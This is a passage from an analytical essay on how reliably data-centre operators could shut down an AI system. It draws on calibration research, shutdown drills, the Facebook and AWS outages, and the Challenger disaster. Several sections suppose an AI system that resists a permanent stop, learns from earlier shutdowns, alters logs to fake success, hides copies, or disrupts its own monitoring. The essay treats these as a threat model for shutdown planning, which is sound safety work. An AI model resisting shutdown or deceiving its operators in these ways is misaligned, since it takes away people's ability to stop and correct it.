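Numerical estimates depend on similar conditions. After comparing underwriters with students, Wright, Bolger and Rowe reviewed the wider evidence in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (2009). They use "learnability" for how well people can learn to make good judgments in a task, which requires relevant data or usable feedback. They add that the question must fall within the expert's normal work and use familiar units. Bolger and Wright had earlier found six studies in which experts performed well and nine in which they performed poorly,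 and thought that learnability and this match with normal work explained the pattern.

American weather forecasters are the standard example of experts who learn well from experience. They have a great deal of data, state a probability of rain and soon find out whether it rained. Life insurance underwriters have a much harder time learning, because a customer may die 20 years into a 25-year policy, too late for anyone to learn from the decision to insure them. Their trainers judge them by how closely they agree with senior colleagues. Wright and colleagues think there may be no feedback at all on judgments about major nuclear hazards.

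People also have to pay attention to feedback to benefit from it. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but they were no better calibrated than lay people when researchers asked how often certain kinds of hand occur. The researchers thought the dealers had little reason to keep track. Similarly, a technician who was never asked to keep a record could reset breakers for 20 years without learning which ones fail most often.

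### From one rack to every copy

The table rates each part of a shutdown against Kahneman and Klein's two conditions. The ratings are judgments based on how the work is done, since nobody has measured operators' accuracy at each part.

| Part of the shutdown | Are there reliable cues? | How often do operators get clear feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate one rack | Yes. The machines go off or stay on | Often, and within seconds |
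| Move traffic to another site | Yes. Traffic and error counts change | Often, at companies that do it routinely |
| Cut power to a whole site | Mostly. The equipment follows fixed rules, but its parts affect one another | Rarely, unless the company holds drills |
| Find every copy | Partly. A running copy uses power and computing, but can look like ordinary work | Almost never. Nobody sees the copy they missed |
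| Obtain authority in time | Few. Each case involves new facts and different people | Almost never |
| Stop a system that works against the shutdown | Unknown. The system might hide or fake them | Almost never |

Operators get so much practice at small shutdowns partly because small things break often. *Sub-Region Failure* (Gasperetti and Xia, 2019) reports that tripped breakers, water leaks and cooling failures are common at Facebook's scale. Planned maintenance gives them more practice. Vantage, which runs data centres, tests some components monthly and others quarterly or yearly, and at some point turns each one off completely. Staff note which alarms sound and which don't (Vantage, *Pulling the plug*, 2017). Finding alarms that fail to sound is especially useful, because an operator could otherwise go years without knowing that one was broken.

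Rerouting traffic can become equally familiar. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, once treated moving its services from one data centre to another as exceptional maintenance. *From exceptional maintenance to automated routine operation* (Lavagetto, 2023) describes how its engineers made the move routine. Someone who has helped with many of these moves has a good basis for predicting the next one.

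Cutting power to a whole site is different mainly because people rarely do it. The batteries, switches and generators behave as regularly as they do in smaller tests, so an operator could learn to predict the result with enough practice. Few get that practice, because owners normally want their sites to stay on.

Finding every copy of a model presents a different difficulty, because a team may never learn that it missed one. Suppose a team searches its cloud accounts, finds nine copies and stops. The search appears to have succeeded whether there were only nine copies or there was also a tenth that did nothing noticeable. The team could therefore repeat this search a hundred times without getting any better at it. People would learn more if a colleague hid harmless test copies beforehand and revealed afterwards how many the team had missed.

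Getting permission in time depends on executives, officials and judges facing a situation that is new to them. An experienced operator knows whom to phone, but predicting what those people will decide is closer to political forecasting. Kahneman and Klein cite research by Philip Tetlock in which highly educated experts forecast long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. A decision within the next hour may well be easier to predict than politics years ahead, but few operators have seen even one decision about stopping a dangerous AI system.

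Asking people about each part of a shutdown and multiplying their answers may not solve these problems. According to Wright and colleagues, splitting a problem up makes people's probabilities more consistent, but one study found that forecasts assembled this way were no better calibrated than direct forecasts. Multiplying also compounds any bias in the separate estimates. For example, suppose a shutdown has six independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and an operator gives each one 98%. The operator would calculate an 89% chance that the whole shutdown works, when the true figure is 53%.

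### Why people underestimate rare failures that they learn about from experience

Even when feedback is quick and clear, people can learn the wrong lesson about rare events. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students in Israel a series of choices between two options with small cash payoffs. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw only two buttons, one for each option. Each click showed one outcome drawn at random from that option, and students could click as often as they liked before choosing which option to play for money.

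One of the six problems offered a choice between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32 points. The gamble was slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Of the 25 students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of the 25 who learned about it by clicking. In all six problems, the students who learned by clicking chose as if they gave the rare outcome less weight than the students who read the odds did, and the difference was statistically significant in five.

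Small samples were an important cause. The students typically clicked about 15 times in total before deciding, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its true probability. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

Many people saw too few rare events even though the clicks were fair. Hertwig and colleagues explain this with 1,000 imaginary people who each draw 20 times from an option with a 10% chance of some event. On average, they should see it twice. About 285 will see it exactly twice and 323 will see it more often, but 392 will see it once or not at all. The group's average is still right because a few people who see the event four or five times balance the larger number who see it too rarely. But the most common error is to think the event is rarer than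 it is.

Recent experience also had more influence. The outcomes in the second half of each student's clicks predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. Since a rare event usually hasn't happened recently, people may give it too little weight even after they have seen it. An operator who saw a generator fail to start eight years ago could remember it clearly and still rely mostly on the years since then without a failure.

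The students who read the odds made the opposite error, choosing as if the rare outcome were more likely than it was. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that this could explain why doctors and parents sometimes disagree about vaccines. Parents read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccination, while few doctors have seen it happen. A similar difference could divide operators, who have seen many uneventful shutdowns, from people who have only read about AI disasters. If so, the operators' calm and the readers' alarm are both unreliable. But the parents read a known probability, whereas nobody knows how likely an AI system is to defeat a shutdown.

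Later work broadly supports these results. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. It found that small samples were the largest cause of the difference between learning by reading and learning by experience, although some difference remained when samples were good enough to remove that problem. *The Future of Decisions From Experience* (Olschewski and colleagues, 2023) cautions that most of this research uses simplified choices between two options. An operator who has isolated thousands of racks has also seen far more than 15 outcomes. The research therefore gives more reason to doubt operators' sense of how often whole-site shutdowns fail than of how often single-rack shutdowns do.

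### What can 200 clean shutdowns prove?

Operators can go through many shutdowns without meeting a rare fault, just as workers at a hazardous plant can retire without seeing a serious accident. Suppose a sticking relay has a 1% chance of spoiling any given shutdown. If the shutdowns are independent, an operator has about an 82% chance (0.99^20) of completing 20 in a row without the relay spoiling one.

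We can also start from a record with no failures and ask how high the failure rate could be. The usual method is to find the rate at which such a good record would occur only 5% of the time. For 200 shutdowns without a failure, we solve (1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, where p is the chance of failure in each shutdown. The answer is about 1.5%, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of shutdowns gives nearly the same answer, unless that number is very small.

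| Shutdowns without a failure | Chance of never having met a 1% fault | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 20 | 82% | 14% |
| 200 | 13% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | Less than 0.01% | 0.3% |

A bound of 1.5% is good enough for many purposes. Someone who isolates a rack every working day would reach 200 isolations in less than a year, but an operator who shuts down a whole site once a year would need 200 years to do the same number of shutdowns. Colleagues at other sites can pool their results, which helps if the sites have similar equipment and wiring.

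The bound also applies only to shutdowns under the same conditions as the earlier ones. When the risks to Meta's electricity supply began to grow in 2022, the company had been running drills for about ten years in which it took a whole region out of service. (A region is a group of data centre buildings that share power and network connections.) The drills had tested whether services could survive losing a region's capacity, but not the kind of power failure that these risks could cause, so Meta could not predict what would happen if a region failed that way. According to an article for @Scale (2023), Meta's engineering conference, "our recovery here was unknown".

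### An opponent that adapts

A relay's record over 200 shutdowns is a fair guide to the 201st, because whether it sticks doesn't depend on whether somebody is watching. This inference assumes that the chance of failure stays the same. An AI system that was trying to keep running could break that assumption by reacting to the reason for a shutdown.

Suppose a system tolerates brief interruptions but would resist a permanent stop. Staff have shut it down 200 times for maintenance and restarted it within a few hours each time. It had no reason to resist any of these shutdowns, so it has the same perfect record as a system that would never resist. Another 2,000 maintenance shutdowns wouldn't help anyone distinguish the two.

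A system could also change between shutdowns. If it can observe which accounts staff disable first and how long they take to cut the network links, it may be better prepared next time. Clean shutdowns would then make a later failure more likely, even though an operator would naturally find them reassuring.

The feedback may be false. Kahneman and Klein use Robin Hogarth's term "wicked" for environments in which experience teaches people the wrong thing. Hogarth's example was an early 20th-century doctor who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. Each new case made him more confident in his predictions. An operator who relies on logs that an AI system can alter faces a similar danger. If the logs show no activity after a shutdown, the operator may count the shutdown as a success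 while a copy is still running.

Acting early can also prevent people from learning. Wright and colleagues repeat an example about a waiter who gives poor service to customers who seem likely to tip badly. The customers leave small tips, and the waiter concludes that the guess was right. Similarly, a team that immediately stops every suspicious agent will never find out which ones would have resisted. Stopping them is probably still the right decision, but the team shouldn't treat the lack of resistance as evidence of what the agents would have done later.

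People can still develop skill against an opponent. Kahneman and Klein count poker and warfare as environments with reliable cues. Poker players learn to beat people who bluff because they play many hands and soon find out whether they won. Security staff who have spent years looking for human intruders have had some similar practice, but they have not had a long series of contests, each with a clear result, against AI systems that try to avoid shutdown. The research on rare events is no substitute for that practice, since Wulff and colleagues excluded studies in which people had to think strategically about other players.

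### Can drills provide the missing feedback?

Companies can give their staff practice before an emergency by running shutdown drills, in which they switch off real equipment and observe the effects. Data Center Knowledge's *Facebook Turned Off Entire Data Center to Test Resiliency* (2014) reported that the company had cut "tens of megawatts" at one site for a whole day, although sceptics had doubted that the team would do it. Two years later, Facebook was shutting down whole sites regularly. Hurricane Sandy's damage to internet infrastructure in 2012 prompted the idea, according to *What Facebook Has Learned from Regularly Shutting Down Entire Data Centers* (2016).

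Dropbox, the file storage company, physically unplugged its San Jose data centre from the rest of its network in November 2021, and its service stayed up. Hardson-Hurley, Delinger and Pham (2022), in *That time we unplugged a data center to test our disaster readiness*, attribute this to more than a year's work by the team responsible.

Allegro, a large online marketplace based in Poland, has repeatedly run shutdown drills. The summary of *Honey, I Shrunk the Data Center!*, a conference talk by Allegro engineering manager Lalak (2025), says the company has been pulling the plug on an entire data centre for five years. Lalak's slides describe a more gradual process, with one drill in a test environment and 13 on the live service that covered between 13% and 99% of one of two sites. Staff appear to have abandoned one of the drills and returned to normal operation.

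Before each drill, Allegro's staff agree on its scope, decide which machines to leave out, write a step-by-step "screenplay" and prepare a fallback plan. They also save everyone's phone numbers and email addresses offline. During the drill, they move traffic to the other site, shut down the servers in an orderly way, test whether the remaining site can carry the load, and start everything up again. Before running a new drill, they check the status of problems found in earlier ones, so the feedback doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

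The slides describe Allegro's staff cutting the power only once, to three racks. The servers came back without trouble, and the team used the test to estimate how long it would take to power off the full site. Simulating a complete power cut was still the project's "ultimate aim". After five years, Allegro's engineers had plenty of experience shutting down most of a site through software, but very little experience cutting its electricity.

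Lalak says the drills gave staff deep knowledge of the platform and made real incidents easier to handle. He also warns that drills can be messy and unpredictable, take a lot of resources, break things on the live service and affect customers. These claims are short headings on slides, without figures. The slides don't compare what staff expected from each drill with what happened, so we can't tell how much their predictions improved.

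Thirteen drills are also too few to reveal much about rare faults. Even if every one had gone perfectly, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 21%. Allegro's site also consists of more than 3,200 small services, and staff make over 8,000 configuration changes a day, so each drill switches off a slightly different system.

The arithmetic for rare random faults understates how useful drills are, because many hidden faults aren't random. If a wire has come loose, or two programs each need the other to start first, the shutdown or restart will fail every time, but nobody will know until someone tries it. One drill is enough to expose such a fault, which is the best argument for a first drill at any site, however experienced its staff are.

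Meta found two faults of this kind while preparing for sudden power cuts. *Lights Out, Systems On* (Meta, 2026) explains that a region is 50 to 60 times the size of the units whose failure Meta's engineers were used to handling. After a power cut, millions of services have to start at once and find one another. Some of the programs that manage all the others depended on one another in a circle, so none of them could start first. This circular dependency was a low risk in normal operation, when most of those programs are already running.

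The other fault was in the shutdown process. Meta's management software signals services to shut down when their machines are about to become unavailable. The signal also shut down parts of the management software, so some services never received it. Engineers solved this by making the management programs ignore power-related shutdown signals. This exception makes sense for recovering from a power cut, but anyone who wanted to stop everything in the region would need to know about it.

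Meta increased the difficulty in stages. Engineers practised on regions not yet in use and on copies of live regions, then on the newest and smallest live ones. Finally, they cut the power to large regions running storage and AI workloads, deliberately taking no precautions immediately beforehand. The tests have mostly covered storage and databases so far, and regions serving live customer traffic are next. This variety matters because Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, found that repeating a task under identical conditions brings smaller and smaller improvements. They note that thousands of hours of city driving don't prepare someone for professional racing.

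Drills in which a data centre is switched off give direct evidence about shutting down a site, but they match an AI shutdown less closely because their purpose is to keep the service running. A drill succeeds when the work moves to other sites and users notice nothing. In an AI shutdown, the same result could mean that the system was still running elsewhere. To practise an AI shutdown, a company would need a different drill, in which staff tried to stop one service everywhere and a separate team looked for anything still running.

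Resistance from the AI is the hardest part of a shutdown to rehearse. A company could ask security specialists to play the AI, or instruct an AI agent in a sealed test environment to stay on. Either exercise would give operators some practice at spotting false logs and hidden copies, but only against tricks the designers had thought of, and a more capable system might use others. Drills can therefore make up for a lack of real experience when equipment behaves consistently, as it does in a power failure, but even a long series of successful drills is weaker evidence about the next attempt when the AI can change what the signs operators rely on mean.

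## How overconfident are engineers about systems they know well?

Where nobody has run a drill, a shutdown plan depends on what engineers expect to happen. Researchers have asked engineers to predict outcomes for embankments, space systems and software projects and to say how sure they were, then compared the predictions with the results. In most of these tests, the engineers were much too sure. The tests apply to AI shutdown only by analogy. Two large computing outages are more closely related, because they exposed things that operators did not know about systems they ran every day.

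### How to measure overconfidence

Suppose an engineer predicts how long ten systems will take to restart, giving a range for each that the engineer is 90% sure contains the true time. About nine of the ranges should contain it. If only five do, the engineer's confidence is 40 percentage points too high.

Bad luck is a possible but unlikely explanation for this result. A perfectly calibrated engineer has a 0.9 chance of being right on each range. If the results are independent, the chance of getting exactly k of the ten ranges right is C(10, k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1¹⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k ranges out of ten. Adding this up for k from 0 to 5 shows that a perfectly calibrated engineer would get five or fewer right about 0.16% of the time. Seven correct ranges would be much weaker evidence of overconfidence, since a calibrated engineer would get seven or fewer right about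 7% of the time.

The calculation only works if the results are independent. One slow storage system might delay every restart, and the five misses would then reflect a single mistake. An engineer can also get a high score by giving ranges too wide to plan with. Someone who predicts that every restart will take between one second and one year will nearly always be right.

### Seven engineers and an embankment

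The best-known test of engineers' confidence is by Mary-Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke (1976). They asked engineers how much more earth builders could add to an embankment for a highway across the tidal marshes north of Boston before the clay underneath gave way. The participants had geological data, the results of test drilling and measurements from before and during the filling, and they could use their own computer models, according to *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques* (Winkler, Hora and Baca, 1992), a review for America's nuclear regulator. The answer was 18.7 feet (5.7 metres).

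*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that the seven engineers were "internationally known" in their field. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and none of the seven ranges contained it. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of this would have been less than 1%. Winkler and colleagues describe the ranges as 95% ranges, which would make the engineers far more overconfident.

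The independence assumption is doubtful because all seven engineers judged the same embankment from the same data. If the clay was unusual in a way the drilling missed, they would all have been wrong for the same reason. The result is good evidence that these engineers were overconfident in this case, but weaker evidence about engineers in general.

Other technical experts have made similar mistakes on larger sets of questions. Winkler and colleagues describe a study by Roger Cooke in which ten experts each answered eight questions about the reliability of space systems. Well-calibrated 90% ranges would have missed about eight of the 80 true values, but the experts' ranges missed 35.

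The engineer John Christian concluded in *Geotechnical Engineering Reliability* (2004) that experts in his field generally estimate average trends well but underestimate how uncertain they are. Gregory Baecher, who has written with Christian, scored 65 of his own probability judgments and found that he was overconfident too. In lecture slides published in Texas A&M University's *27th Spencer J. Buchanan Lecture Booklet* (2021), he adds that people can learn to be better calibrated, though it takes time.

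Overconfidence can also keep engineers from estimating a risk at all. Slovic and colleagues noted that about 1 in 300 new dams failed when the reservoir first filled, yet engineers typically did not calculate a probability of failure for a new dam. After the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, a congressional committee blamed engineers who had been certain they had solved the many serious problems that arose during construction.

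### Does experience help software engineers?

Software projects are closer to operators' work than embankments are. For *Better Sure than Safe?*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken searched more than 100 projects at six organisations for records of the ranges developers gave for how long their work would take and of how long it actually took. Only three projects had usable records of both, so most teams had no way to learn from their ranges.

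In those three projects, developers gave a minimum and a maximum for each of 49 pieces of work, and thought it very unlikely that the true figure would fall outside that range. The ranges contained the true figure only 33%, 44% and 21% of the time. Each project's total was still within 15% of the estimate, perhaps because errors on separate pieces of work cancelled out. The developers' best guesses were therefore useful for planning a whole project, but their ranges were nearly useless. In one project, the ranges would have needed to be more than eight times as wide to contain 90% of the results.

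Computer science students did better. Across 13 student projects, 62% of the 90% ranges contained the actual value. This suggests that years of practice don't automatically correct overconfidence. It doesn't prove that experience makes people worse, because the students had learned about overconfidence on their course and nobody expected them to give narrow ranges.

Jørgensen and colleagues also ran an experiment with 20 professionals from one company, who had worked in software for a median of 4.8 years. Each read the specification of a project the company had already completed, estimated the working hours it would take and gave a 90% range. The project had taken about 2,400 hours. The participants then discussed their estimates in teams of four, with one person from each role, and agreed on a joint answer.

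| Who gave the estimate | Median best estimate (hours) | Average width of range, as a share of the best estimate | Ranges that contained 2,400 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement managers, who deal with customers | 1,550 | 0.7 | 2 of 5 |
| User interaction designers | 1,260 | 0.5 | 0 of 5 |
| Project managers | 960 | 0.3 | 0 of 5 |
| Software developers | 660 | 0.5 | 0 of 5 |
| Teams, after discussion | 1,500 | 0.5 | 2 of 5 |

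All 20 people underestimated the work, and the developers, who presumably knew the most about programming, had the lowest median estimate. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that the developers split the project into detailed tasks and left some out. The less technical staff may have compared the project with whole projects they remembered, which would have included easily forgotten tasks and unexpected problems.

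The researchers concluded that a technical background made people more confident but did not improve their ranges. That conclusion is too strong for a study of five people in each role judging one project, especially since the designers' ranges were as narrow as the developers' and also missed every time. The explanation is still plausible, and it would apply to a shutdown. An operator who lists every step in detail could write a convincing plan that omits a cloud account somebody opened two years ago. A colleague with less technical knowledge might give a better estimate by asking how long the last three big migrations took and how many surprises there were.

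An earlier study by Jørgensen and Sjøberg looked at software maintainers, whose work is even closer to an operator's. Experienced maintainers were worse at predicting which tasks would run into major unexpected problems than a simple model whose only input was whether the task was small or large.

Some of this overconfidence may come from how people treat the percentages. Jørgensen and colleagues asked 105 students to estimate a programming task by giving a range at one of four confidence levels. The ranges were about the same width at every level, although they should have been about four times as wide at 99% as at 50%. Jørgensen found in *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals* that professionals also tend to ignore the percentage. An operator who claims to be "99% sure" that a shutdown would work may therefore mean little more than that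 they are sure.

People may also give narrow ranges to appear competent, even when they feel uncertain. One developer told Jørgensen and colleagues that very wide ranges would be "interpreted as a total lack of competence". An operator whose manager asks whether the company could stop its AI might feel the same pressure to answer "yes" rather than "probably, but I can't be sure about the test servers".

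Quick feedback, which researchers on intuition consider essential for learning, was not enough to correct overconfidence in software estimates. Gruschke and Jørgensen, in *Assessing Uncertainty of Software Development Effort Estimates*, paid five student developers and ten professionals to do a series of small programming tasks. Before each task, the developers estimated how long it would take and how likely the true time was to fall within certain distances of the estimate. They learned the result as soon as they finished. Most were overconfident at the start and stayed that way.

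The participants who improved had used an explicit method for judging their uncertainty instead of intuition, although not everyone with a method improved. For example, a developer might check how often earlier estimates had been within 10% of the actual result and use that rate for the next task. With only 15 participants, the study can't establish how many developers would learn this way. The feedback also included only the size of their errors, not the causes.

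### Why familiar systems seem better understood than they are

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described one possible cause of overconfidence in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks, then to write step-by-step explanations of how some of them worked and rate their understanding again. The ratings fell because people discovered they couldn't explain what they thought they understood.

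Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for devices than for facts, such as the names of capital cities, or procedures, such as how to bake something. People know whether they can name a capital, but they seldom have to explain how a lock works from beginning to end. The illusion was also stronger for devices with a higher ratio of visible to hidden parts. Seeing the parts seems to make people feel they know how the parts work together.

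Data centres have plenty of visible parts, such as racks, cables and screens full of measurements, while the dependencies between programs are mostly invisible. Operators could therefore overestimate how well they understand what would happen if a site went offline. But most participants in these experiments were students who had never repaired a lock. Operators have to explain faults and then fix them, which should expose many gaps in their understanding. The illusion is more likely to persist for parts of a system that have never broken.

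In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning asked people how familiar they were with a list of financial terms, including some the researchers had invented, such as "annualized credit". People who considered themselves knowledgeable about personal finance were more likely to claim to know the invented terms. The same happened with biology, and the pattern persisted even when people were warned that some of the terms were fictitious.

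The researchers then gave some people an easy geography quiz, which made them feel more knowledgeable about geography. These people claimed familiarity with more non-existent American towns than people who had taken a hard quiz or no quiz. This suggests that feeling like an expert can itself cause people to claim knowledge they don't have. Years of successful restarts might similarly lead an operator to overstate how well they understand an unfamiliar shutdown control. However, the participants were not professionals speaking about their own jobs, so the size of any such effect among operators is unknown.

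Experience also does little to help people notice what a diagram leaves out. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw a chart of the reasons a car might fail to start and estimated how often each was the cause. People who saw the full chart attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw a chart without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. They would have attributed about 47% to "other" if they had noticed what was missing, but their estimate was only about double the first group's. Professional mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches.

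The mechanics knew that ignition systems fail, but they didn't think of ignition when the chart left it out. A shutdown plan that omits a network link or a set of test machines could mislead an experienced operator in the same way, even one who would remember the missing item if asked about it directly.

### Facebook locks itself out

On 4 October 2021, Facebook and its other services disappeared from the internet for about six hours. The internet company Cloudflare wrote in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* that it looked as if someone had "pulled the cables" from all of Facebook's data centres at once. The next day, Santosh Janardhan, Facebook's executive in charge of infrastructure, explained the cause in *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021).

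During routine maintenance, staff issued a command to check the spare capacity of the backbone, the private network that links the company's data centres. The command disconnected the whole backbone instead. An auditing tool should have blocked it, but the tool had a bug.

The disconnection then triggered a safety measure. Facebook runs domain name system (DNS) servers, which other computers use to find its services. If one of these servers can't reach the data centres, it stops announcing its location to the rest of the internet. This is sensible when one server has a bad connection, since traffic can go to another. But because the backbone was down, all the servers stopped announcing their locations at the same time.

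Staff could not connect through the normal network, and the separate emergency network was also down. The loss of DNS had broken many of the tools they used to investigate outages. The company sent engineers to the data centres, where security measures slowed them down by making the buildings hard to enter and the equipment hard to modify.

Each of these arrangements had a reasonable purpose. Facebook's engineers probably understood most of them individually, but they had not prepared for all of them failing together. Janardhan wrote that the company had long practised losing a region but had never simulated losing the backbone. The clearest sign that the engineers misunderstood the system is that the emergency network, their backup route for reaching the equipment, failed when they needed it.

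The outage also supports the view that large systems are easy to stop. One mistaken command took services used by billions of people offline within minutes. If an AI system had depended on that backbone to communicate with its users or with copies elsewhere, it would have lost contact too.

However, not all the machines had stopped. According to Janardhan, quoted in Communications of the ACM, the DNS servers had become unreachable "even though they were still operational". An AI system on one of Facebook's servers could have kept running while staff were unable to stop it remotely. Operators planning a shutdown need to know whether cutting the network first would disable the tools they need for later steps. If it would, they need someone at the equipment before they cut the network.

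Facebook's explanation is the best source on the cause of the outage, but it is not an independent investigation, as BTW Media's *Meta's six-hour disappearance* pointed out. It also doesn't record what individual engineers had predicted. The outage therefore shows that the company's shared understanding of its systems had serious gaps, but not how confident anyone had been in that understanding.

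### Amazon Web Services finds a failure without a procedure

The Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage on 19 and 20 October 2025 began with a timing error, according to the company's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025). DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services rely on. One program regularly writes a new plan for the database's DNS records. Three copies of a second program apply the plans, and they run independently in case one fails.

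That night, one copy was unusually slow. While it was still applying an old plan, another copy applied a newer one and began deleting outdated plans. The slow copy then replaced the new plan with its old one, which the other copy deleted. This left the database with no addresses, so other programs couldn't find it. The automatic system couldn't repair the empty record, so staff had to correct it by hand.

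They restored the records in under three hours, but the outage continued. The system that starts new virtual machines (rented computers that share physical hardware) has to keep renewing a lease on each physical server, and it needs the database to do so. Many leases expired while the database was unavailable. When the database returned, the system tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out and had to be restarted. AWS wrote that it had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this. The service for starting virtual machines did not fully recover until about 14 hours after the outage began.

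AWS's engineers presumably knew that this system needed the database, since their colleagues had built it that way, but they had not foreseen what it would do when the database came back after a long outage. Someone can therefore know a large system's dependencies and still be wrong about how it will behave.

Another example affected customers who tried to report problems. AWS had moved its support service to a different region as planned, and had designed it to keep working if a program that checks customers' accounts stopped responding. Instead, the program returned invalid information, which the designers had not planned for, and the support service locked out legitimate customers. An AI system that interfered with its own monitoring could deliberately cause the same kind of problem.

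Both sides of the shutdown question can cite this outage, too. A rare coincidence between two programs disrupted a large part of the internet, which shows that big systems can fail more easily than their owners intend. But virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy, so an AI agent on one of them might have kept working even if it lost access to its database. The outage mainly prevented people from starting new machines, which would slow an AI system trying to spread but would not remove its existing copies.

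### Experts who are right as often as they expect

Experts aren't always overconfident. Winkler and colleagues describe 17,514 rain forecasts by professional forecasters in Chicago that were almost perfectly calibrated. Doctors in intensive care units were also reasonably well calibrated when they estimated patients' chances of survival, and the most experienced doctors performed best overall. Auditors who estimated figures in company accounts were, if anything, slightly underconfident.

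The forecasters' skill did not extend to every question about the weather. In another study, forecasters gave probabilities for the next day's average temperature, the temperature four and five days ahead, and the total rainfall over five days. Results that should have occurred only 2% of the time, given their forecasts, occurred 30% of the time. They did about as badly as lay people do on general knowledge questions. The questions were in the forecasters' own field, but they were harder and came in an unfamiliar form.

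For operators, predicting whether a particular server will restart after an update might be like forecasting tomorrow's rain, while predicting whether every copy of an AI system would stop is more like forecasting five-day rainfall.

Outages are also a biased sample of operators' judgments. Companies publish explanations when something goes badly wrong, but they rarely report that an engineer cancelled a command because it seemed risky. Even if operators make a thousand sound decisions for each one that causes an outage, the public record will contain mostly the bad ones.

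Even the reports on failures describe some good judgment. Facebook's staff realised that turning everything back on at once could overload electrical systems, because power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts. They brought services back gradually, using what they had learned from drills. At AWS, engineers had no procedure to follow but worked out that they had to reduce incoming work before restarting parts of the lease system. When automatic health checks later kept removing working equipment from service, staff solved the problem by turning off the automatic removal.

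These decisions show that operators can understand an unfamiliar failure quickly once they can see it. Predicting a failure in advance is a different skill, and a shutdown would require both. Operators who had overestimated their chances might still rescue a failing shutdown if the AI system didn't use the delay to move or hide.

### Would operators think shutdown too easy or too hard?

Research on overconfidence predicts that operators will be too sure of their answers, but not in which direction they will be wrong. An estimated range that is too narrow can miss on either side. In Jørgensen and colleagues' three industrial projects, work took less time than the estimated minimum slightly more often than it exceeded the maximum. In the experiment with 20 professionals, everyone's best estimate was too low.

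Predictions about repairs are just as inconsistent. Winkler and colleagues compared experts' estimates of repair times at nuclear plants with the plants' records. In nine of 12 cases, the experts' average estimate was too long, perhaps because they were being deliberately cautious. In another study, engineers considerably underestimated how long it would take to repair generators.

People may skew their estimates to avoid the mistake with worse consequences. Doctors in one study greatly overestimated patients' probability of having pneumonia, and Winkler and colleagues suggest that this may be because missing a sick patient is worse than worrying about a healthy one. Operators get blamed for outages, so they have a reason to exaggerate the chance that a system will go down. That habit of treating everything as fragile could make them think AI is easier to stop than it is.

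Their training could also have the opposite effect. Someone who has spent a career making sure no single failure stops a service might think that stopping it deliberately would be very hard. They might also say "we can't shut that down" when they mean that shutting it down would harm customers. A manager who took this literally would conclude that the company had no way to stop its AI.

The likely direction of error depends on the question, because unknown dependencies and unknown copies have opposite effects. Any dependency an operator doesn't know about makes it more likely that cutting a particular link or database would disrupt an AI service. Engineers at Facebook and AWS both took far more offline than they intended. Operators who trust their backups may therefore overestimate how hard this kind of shutdown is.

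A full shutdown requires every copy to stop and stay stopped, so the things an operator doesn't know about mostly make success less likely. A forgotten test server, a second cloud account or a customer's copy can defeat the shutdown, and few comparable surprises would help it. Operators who overlook copies would overestimate their chances, much as developers who left tasks out of their lists underestimated the work. This is the stronger reason to expect operators to think a full shutdown is easier than it is, though nobody appears to have tested this with operators.

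The difficulty of the question may have a similar effect. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes laboratory studies in which overconfidence was greatest when people did little better than guessing and shrank as their accuracy rose. Once people were right more than 80% of the time, they often became underconfident. Operators might therefore underestimate their chances of isolating a rack, which they can nearly always do, and overestimate their chances of finding every copy of a model.

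## How do repeated successes make warning signs look normal?

Researchers usually measure overconfidence in individuals, but a whole team can also come to misjudge what is safe. Normalised deviance is a group's gradual acceptance of departures from its own safety standards because nothing bad has followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea while studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. NASA's engineers had plenty of hands-on experience with the part that failed, because they had been examining damage to it for years.

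### How NASA came to fly with damaged seals

Rubber-like O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. On Challenger's last flight, the O-rings in one joint failed to seal, and hot gas burned through. Engineers had found O-rings eroded by hot gas after earlier flights.

In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes how she reconstructed nearly a decade of decisions about the shuttle's boosters from interviews, testimony and more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents. Engineers repeatedly found unexpected damage after a flight and treated it as a possible sign of danger. Each time, they analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable, and the shuttle flew again.

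The first of these decisions set a numerical standard for tolerable erosion, and the successful flight that followed made it a precedent. Engineers could then compare new damage with what the shuttle had already survived, instead of with the original expectation that the O-rings would not erode. They gradually accepted more erosion, in what Vaughan calls "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

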